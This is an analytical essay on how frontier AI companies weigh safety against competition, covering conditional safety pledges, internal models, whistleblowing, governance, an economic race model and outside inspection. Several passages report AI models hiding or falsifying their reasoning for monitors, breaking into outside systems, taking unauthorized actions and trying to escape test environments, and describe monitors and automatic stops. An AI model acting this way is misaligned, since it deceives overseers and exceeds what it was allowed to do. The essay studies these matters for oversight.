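The promises to delay cover only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The promises are also least likely to apply in a tight race, because Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead and would need strong evidence about every close rival to conclude that they were all careful.

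Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments when "competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down unless regulators were involved. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

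A better argument for such clauses comes from the stag hunt, where each company does best by matching the other. A company that promises to be careful if its rivals are gives them a reason to be careful, while an unconditional promise benefits them equally whether they are careful or not. An unconditional promise also does little good if everyone expects the company to drop it under pressure. Anthropic dropped its promise before any rival had forced it to, and wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

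Every company can use a rival's carelessness to excuse its own. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a terrorist attack, and a second raises it to only 11%, because most attackers already have what they need. Each company can then truthfully argue that, while the other's model remains unguarded, its own safeguards would reduce the risk by just one percentage point. Yet the two models together are responsible for the entire 11% risk.

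OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's partly prevents this. Two companies that both follow such a rule can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each must stay above the rival it cites. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that follows no such rule. OpenAI must also judge a competitor's safeguards from the outside, when a low opinion of them would be convenient.

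Anthropic requires extra approval when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies are creating anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. These requirements discourage the company from using that argument, though an internal rule cannot do much more than that.

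The rewrite also damaged trust in Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. Anthropic still showed restraint after dropping its binding promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, though no rule required it to. But such restraint now depends on the judgement of the company's current leaders, and a rival can't rely on that in its own planning as it could on a rule.

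### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these procedures concentrate on release, but a company can start using a model long before selling it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. It had no plans to sell the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model during that time.

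OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, addresses this gap. It describes protections during research, while staff use a model internally, and after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that the break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

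According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models at the research stage without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then stop within 35 seconds.

Automatic stops help protect safety decisions from deadlines because nobody has to argue for a stop on a busy day. But people still decide how sensitive the alarm should be and when to restart, and a team that is behind schedule will have little patience with false alarms. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and a list of safeguards doesn't show how often they fail.

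*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could fix this or whether the companies should stop training new models.

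The report is hard to dismiss because it has so many sources, but their number doesn't show what share of employees agree, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a journalist. Neither company denied the central claim in the reply Mills reports. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

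Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not stop a model from escaping during a test, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Keeping models internal could relieve the pressure to rush a launch, but it could also remove the point at which a company must stop and show that a model is safe. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

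### Staff who object

Employees see problems before a board does, and they can refuse, complain, resign or talk to the press. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, agreed with him. According to Fortune (2026), another researcher, Marks, blamed the companies' decision to keep building on commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and said that more senior employees were more concerned.

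eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes Coxon's fear that even a careful company could eventually accept greater risks to avoid falling behind. He did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners. The article also reports results from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, which grades companies' policies and governance. Anthropic got a C+ overall and OpenAI a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety, which is low but better than a year earlier.

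Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such an agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for life. OpenAI apologised and changed its exit documents that year.

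A channel for reporting breaches would not have helped Coxon, because he wasn't alleging a breach. An employee who thinks a release is too dangerous even though it follows every rule needs a different route. Anthropic offers a partial one by showing full risk reports to at least 200 employees and passing internal feedback to the chief executive, and then to the board and the trust. The feedback is not binding, and Mills' sources are evidently not satisfied with such routes. Several employees of frontier companies told her that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that these executives would put profit first.

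Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Although the dispute was not about a single release, it showed that a board's legal power can have little effect when employees and investors back the chief executive.

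### Owners, trusts and shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it harder for shareholders to argue that directors breached their duty by delaying a profitable model, but it doesn't require directors to delay one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, so outsiders whom a model might harm cannot.

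When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its nonprofit foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it ever had.

Anthropic's trust works more slowly. It can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. It also selects directors, through whom it could eventually change who runs the company. The board only has to consult the trust on changes to the safety policy. In an ordinary release, the chief executive makes the decision and the trust learns of it afterward.

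When these companies have publicly held something back, managers have announced and explained the decision. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in an essay. No public account credits a trust, foundation or board committee with stopping either company's release, and none of these bodies has yet been seen to overrule a chief executive who wanted to launch. They may still have had some influence, because a chief executive who expects a veto may withdraw a model before anyone has to use one, and the public would see only the withdrawal.

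Share offerings bring in owners who have no duty to care about the company's public purpose. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI had also been preparing an offering, but said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). For now, the delay keeps OpenAI's managers from facing the pressure of a daily share price, though its private investors also want a return.

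Trying to attract investors can affect a company's safeguards well before it sells shares. In early September, while both companies were preparing their offerings, Anthropic released updated models that addressed complaints about cost and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios. Fewer needless refusals benefit everybody, but the same commercial motive would also give a company reason to remove some necessary ones.

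Anthropic's new shareholders had reason to expect its caution, since Amodei had called for slower development two months before they could buy shares, and the share price rose on news of the training delay. But they have not yet experienced a quarter in which a rival sells a better model while Anthropic withholds its own.

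## How much can one careful company achieve while its rivals race?

A company that holds back alone gives up part of its lead and removes only the danger from its own models. It can achieve much more if its rivals follow. Anthropic's founders started the company partly hoping that rivals would follow its example. In November 2026, Anthropic announced several costly steps it had taken without waiting for anyone else.

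### How a good example is supposed to spread

The race to the top, as Amodei described it that month, works in several ways. Anthropic publishes its technical safety methods, which other companies can adopt. Good practices attract talented recruits, so competitors have to match those practices or lose people. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of its models' risks, which should help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei wants to show that careful practices are possible and let "market-like forces" spread them. He denies that the idea means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

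If this works, a rival that loses researchers because it lacks some safeguard has a commercial reason to add it, even if no customer would notice. But the effect is limited to practices that job applicants can see from outside and care about. Few applicants could know, for instance, what share of test transcripts a company's monitors cover.

Amodei says that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect as recruits. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that it could mislead rivals. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice it is known for, and the companies they turned down would overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. The mistake would do little harm if the practice is good, though a rival that discovered it might drop the practice.

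Amodei also acknowledges a "real tension" in the theory. A leading company can push the others harder to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues from this that a company has less excuse for pushing the frontier forward if it can set a good example from second place. The disagreement depends on how much influence a company loses by coming second, which neither of them estimates.

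### Looking for traces of copying

Amodei doesn't name the practices that rivals took over, so the theory has to be checked against public dates.

| Practice | Order in which companies took it up | What else could explain the order |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | METR had proposed the idea, and the British government had asked for safety policies |
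| Promise of embedded evaluators | Anthropic in September 2026, OpenAI about a day later | OpenAI had been discussing slower development for weeks |
| Automatic blocks on suspicious model behaviour | OpenAI and Anthropic, both in summer 2026 | Models from both companies had broken into outside systems |
| Slowing training for safety | OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November | Accidents at both companies |
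| Safeguards that depend on what rivals do | Google DeepMind in February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025, Anthropic in February 2026 | All three feared falling behind |

The clearest case of one company copying another is the promise of embedded evaluators. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. His public reply named the source of the idea, which makes the influence easy to trace. Still, OpenAI copied a promise, which is easier than copying a practice, and Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic inside the company in recent weeks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing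 AI responsibly.

The safety frameworks are better evidence in one respect, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote and published theirs. They also bear on the dispute about second place, because the practice spread even though Anthropic was behind OpenAI in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market. This favours Mowshowitz's position, although one case can't show how much faster the practice would have spread from a leader.

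OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring tools look more like the result of two companies learning from similar accidents. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's system, which alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks actions that look like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

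Anthropic did not clearly set the example for training pauses. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported OpenAI's pause on 18 August. Anthropic had begun moving engineers to security in April, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) appeared two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also paused at an awkward time. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, notes that OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic.

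Weaker standards have spread in the same way as stronger ones. Anthropic was the last of the three companies to make some of its safeguards depend on its rivals' behaviour. If the order in which the companies adopted safety frameworks is evidence of a race to the top, the order in which they added these conditions is also evidence of a race to the bottom.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) supports Amodei's case a little. It calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That is a reasonable reading of the record, but it leaves open how large the improvement was and whether it made up for the extra speed that Anthropic added to the race.

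### What Anthropic did without its rivals

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

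Anthropic has paused general releases until it improves its classifiers, the filters that catch misuse, and this has delayed some launches. Over several months, it has moved dozens of people from building stronger models to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability research leaders. Whenever it finishes a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models. Amodei said this trial period might get longer.

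Other measures received less attention. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) adds that Anthropic has begun checking how major new algorithms affect alignment and monitoring before using them in training. These checks could matter more than their brief mention suggests, because a new training method might make models stronger but their reasoning harder for people to follow.

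Some of these steps, such as protecting the weights, benefit the company as well as the public, and a newly listed company would probably fix thousands of security issues anyway. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for giving up senior capability researchers, because rivals keep theirs. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

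According to a footnote to Amodei's essay, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay to its next AI model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report that quotes the footnote.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the measures through their model of AI progress. They estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think the model slightly understates the effect. The delay probably has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. A better training method discovered in December is ready for use in January, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

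The 14-day wait would achieve more than a later start for one training run, though it sounds weaker. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly develops its own successors, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Unlike a later start, the wait interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next, and it does so with every new generation.

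Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days, even assuming that nobody makes any progress during the waits. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping.

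Outsiders also can't tell whether the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong copy of the announcement asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that faking a public delay would be reckless because some employee would probably expose it. 刘 reports similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause, since outsiders could not tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly. Outsiders could settle the question in either case with internal schedules from before the decision, but neither company has published them.

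Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do. He thinks that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, without conditions. In the same LessWrong discussion, RogerDearnaley gave a numerical version of the usual counterargument. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake, because less careful developers would build the technology anyway.

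That argument leaves out the chance that Anthropic stays in the race and loses, and the chance that a dramatic stop persuades governments to halt everyone. If Anthropic has only an even chance of getting there first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome instead of 80%. If a general halt would raise that chance to 95%, stopping alone is better than staying once it has more than about a 29% chance of causing one. With the original 80%, it would need more than 57%. These figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. People who favour stopping tend to believe it would change other people's decisions, while their opponents tend to think it would mostly change who wins.

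A third possibility is to race now and use the lead later, when the danger is greatest. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company's real plan is to reach the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use the lead for alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. If that is right, the six weeks Anthropic has just given up are longer than the lead it will have at that point.

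### What a month of delay costs a racing company

All these estimates take the rivals' behaviour as given. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how rivals respond and calculates how much the danger must fall for a racing company to accept one more month of delay.

In Gan's model, the takeoff period begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research (making models stronger). In the baseline race, each company puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. If any company causes a catastrophe, defined as a loss of control over misaligned AI, every company loses all its future earnings.

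Gan models the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when everyone races, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

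Delay lowers this total by giving safety researchers more time to learn before models reach each new level of capability, but raises it by prolonging exposure to dangerous models at every level. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at all later levels to about 36% of what it would have been, so the learning outweighs the longer exposure and delay reduces the danger. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in H when all the companies take one more month.

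The price of that month depends on four numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing companies | 3 |
| r | Loss in value when a payoff comes a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ (kappa) | How strongly an early arrival improves a company's odds of winning the market | 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies the odds against a rival by about 2.5 |
| π (pi) | Share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

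If one of three evenly matched companies arrives a month late, it loses 0.25% of its expected value by waiting. Its chance of winning the prize also drops by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three. Because the prize is worth one and a half times the company's expected value, it loses another 2.5% from that drop, for a total loss of 2.75%.

In return, the company gets only a third of V, because it creates only a third of the danger and its rivals have not slowed down. Waiting is worthwhile only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, so V itself has to be at least 8.25%. For any number of companies, the condition is

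V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the baseline numbers, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The first would be 0.25% if each company counted all the danger it creates, so the externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points. The second comes entirely from the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, all three companies take the month together. Nobody's odds change and the whole reduction in danger counts, so the month is worthwhile as soon as V exceeds r, or 0.25%. A racing company would need the month to add 33 times as much safety before taking it. If the risk started at 75%, racing companies would turn down a shared month that lowered it to 73.5%, while companies under a common rule would accept one that lowered it only to 74.9%.

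### One company slows down, or all of them do

Gan uses these conditions to calculate how fast the companies go in different situations. The following results are for the case where all the companies behave alike.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
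| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly amounts to a halt. Capability still advances because Gan assumes that each company's computing power doubles every six months whatever happens, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of a company's chips would provide more computing power than all the chips it had at the start.

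If one company adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. If one company alone cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

A lone careful company lowers the overall risk mainly by almost removing itself as one of three sources of danger. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would still fall to about 61% if its rivals ignored it and kept racing at 50%. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about four more points. By holding back, the company arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

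In the model, when one company slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company has without it, where N is the number of companies. With three companies, the threshold is a ratio of 3, which is also the baseline ratio, so one company slowing down slightly has almost no effect on the others. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would also fail, because each would gain by breaking it.

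The same formulas give a rough estimate of the effect of Anthropic's six weeks. If those weeks delayed the company's progress through the takeoff by a full six weeks, its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%, and the overall risk would fall from 75% to about 74%. If Lifland is right that the real delay is two or three days, both effects are too small to notice.

### More safety research at the same speed

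A company could also keep its speed and devote more computing power to safety. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. The racing companies then raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk is 4.1%.

The companies speed up because, with better safety research, another month of delay at their old speed no longer removes enough danger to be worth the wait. This accounts for only part of the remaining risk. With capability research held at 50%, Gan's formulas still give a risk of about 46%. The faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit, and the rest of the gap between the companies' risk and the risk under the common rule exists because they were already going too fast. Gan therefore expects little from agreements that cover safety controls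 but don't limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

The 75% figure also shows a weakness in the model. A company that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability has none left for customers. The model allows this only because Gan leaves sales revenue out of the companies' goals. Real companies need income to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less.

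### If every company published everything

If every company open-sourced all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so arriving early would no longer win the prize. Each company's research would also advance a frontier they all share, changing the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, and each company would weigh the full danger against the full benefit of speed. With both reasons for racing gone, the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anybody forcing them.

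Gan presents this as an ideal case. A company that publishes late has a head start until it publishes, any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again, and foreign rivals can read whatever it publishes. The only catastrophe in the model is loss of control, so the calculation also leaves out the danger that publishing the findings behind the strongest AI models would help people who want to build a weapon with them.

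The result also implies that sharing safety methods and sharing capability findings affect the race differently. Amodei's race to the top relies on sharing safety methods, which can make every company's models less dangerous but doesn't weaken any company's motive to arrive first. Only sharing capability findings would remove that motive, and those are the findings a company in a race has most reason to keep secret.

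### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring them. Gan also assumed that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. Gan therefore took the race as given and worked out how attractive the prize must be to explain it. The 8.3% figure follows from this choice of κ, so it is not independent evidence of commercial pressure.

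Gan tests the conclusions by recalculating everything for an assumed racing risk of 25%. One comparison measures how much of the gap between racing and a common rule comes from the contest for the prize rather than from the externality. The result depends on which is removed first, because each makes the other worse.

| | Racing risk assumed to be 75% | Racing risk assumed to be 25% |
|---|---|---|
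| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value a racing company demands from a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same as a multiple of the common rule's demand | 33 | 6.9 |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the externality becomes the larger cause on average. Companies would then still move too fast if the prize for arriving first were removed, putting 5.2% of their computing power into capability research instead of the 0.72% under the common rule. Below a racing risk of about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the externality alone push companies beyond 50%. Gan notes that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. The survey questions weren't about a full-speed takeoff, for which the answers would presumably be higher,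 but many researchers might still choose a number too low for the main calculation to work.

The length of the takeoff matters too. If it takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed 50%. With κ kept at 0.075 and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, companies race at the highest speed the model allows. The forecasts Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months, so a takeoff this short is a realistic possibility.

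Slowing down also helps only if safety research makes progress in the extra time. Without that progress, a slower takeoff would only mean longer exposure to the risk, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Gan set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed it also applies to a pause. Readers who think alignment research makes little progress without stronger models to study have the most reason to doubt the 69-month figure.

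A common rule reduces risk more than lone restraint does even if the exact percentages are wrong, provided only that the danger comes from several companies, that delay makes each of them safer, and that companies benefit from arriving early. Gan gives figures for a lone company only at the 75% risk, but the same calculation can be done at 25%. If two rivals ignored the third company's restraint, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18 or 19%, compared with 3.8% under a common rule. At both starting risks, one careful company out of three removes most of its own share of the danger and little more.

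The size of the advantage is less certain, because Gan leaves out foreign competitors. Anthropic's chief executive puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, so American companies that took 69 months would lose the lead long before they finished. The version of the common rule that adds at most 12 months is closer to their real position, and it lowers the risk only to 47%. That is ten points lower than the risk when one American company gives up the race almost entirely.

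### Putting the race to the top into the model

In Gan's model, a careful company influences its rivals only through the prize. The rivals never copy its methods, so the model leaves out the effect Amodei counts on. But Gan also varies how much companies learn from safety research, and published methods that helped everyone would have the same effect as increasing that learning.

If every company learned 25% faster, the racing risk would fall from 75% to 66%, although a faster race would offset some of the benefit. Learning 50% faster would lower the risk to 59%, close to the 57% achieved when a single company almost leaves the race, and doubling the rate would lower it to 44%. A company that published very good safety methods could therefore do as much good as one that almost left the race, while keeping its customers.

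The model can also be used to estimate how much risk Anthropic adds by joining the race. The risk is 53% with two racing companies and 75% with three, because each has one more rival to beat. To offset the risk it adds, the third company would have to make everybody's safety research between one and a half times and twice as productive. All the doubts about Gan's inputs apply to this estimate too. It also assumes that the companies are equally careful, while Amodei's case depends on Anthropic being more careful than the company that would otherwise be in its place.

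## Can outside inspection make safety promises believable?

Outsiders usually can't see whether a company keeps a promise to test thoroughly or go slowly, whereas rivals can try a published safety method for themselves. For instance, the public learned only from insiders that OpenAI had reportedly never given its alignment team the computing power it had promised. If outsiders can't tell whether a promise was kept, a company gains little trust by keeping it and faces few consequences for breaking it.

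A company also has reasons to downplay its own failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including one about a letter in which the company told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

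The earlier two-company stag hunt gives a rough idea of what an inspector could add. With a 40% chance of disaster, a company should be careful only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be. Suppose it starts out 60% sure, and an inspector visits the rival and finds no breach. If the inspector never accuses a careful company and catches half of the careless ones, the visit raises the company's confidence to 75%, which is not quite enough. An inspector who catches 80% of careless companies raises it to 88%, and one who catches 20% raises it only to 65%. So inspection can lead both companies to be careful instead of rushing, but only if the inspector is good at finding breaches and the rival knows it.

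### What an outsider gets to see

| Form | What the outsider sees | When | Who pays | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety report | Only what the company publishes | At a release, or every few months | The company | Whatever the company chooses, beyond what the law requires |
| Test before release | The model for a few days or weeks, and the company's answers to questions | Shortly before release | Varies, though METR tested Claude models unpaid | Usually a summary, which Anthropic could edit in METR's case |
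| Audit of process | Procedures and records, or an internal risk report | At intervals, mostly looking back | Usually the audited company | Whatever the contract allows |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, staff and training while the work goes on | Continuously | Not settled | Findings, minus the company's redactions |

Published reports can be franker than a sceptic would expect. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in its protections against biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the report's most serious disclosure. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these protections, until April 2026. No customer or rival could have discovered it, and for the same reason outsiders cannot tell how many similar gaps a company has left out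 of its reports.

Tests before release let outsiders examine the model itself, but only briefly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It judged, based partly on extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

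For the next version, Mythos 5.1, the main evidence came from Anthropic. METR (2026) worked from the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Three weeks later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and said it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds or whether the model was aligned. Someone told only that an independent group tested the model could easily assume it had checked both.

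Testers can also underestimate a model by testing it without the software that customers will attach to it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has warned that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Governments can test models too, and would not depend on developers for fees. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a government review before release, but PPC Land (2026) describes it as voluntary, so a company rushing to release a model can decline the review.

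An auditor examines how a company reached its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. Testing the model alone would not have exposed the survey's flaws, which matter because the company will use the same methods on its next model.

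Ideally, the same inspector would assess every company so that rivals could trust one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally and customers never see.

### Examiners inside the bank

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks throughout the year. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and rate the bank's condition. A bank can't send them away, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business.

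Some evidence from banking suggests that close supervision reduces risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because of their size rank within their district. The banks that received more attention held safer loans, yet grew just as fast and were just as profitable. Supervisors did not assign their attention at random, so other differences between the banks could explain part of this result.

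The failures of outside inspection are better known than its successes. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years. The agency did not force the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual's fees supplied 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, and banks could to some extent choose their regulator. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, had switched to the agency from another regulator in 2007.

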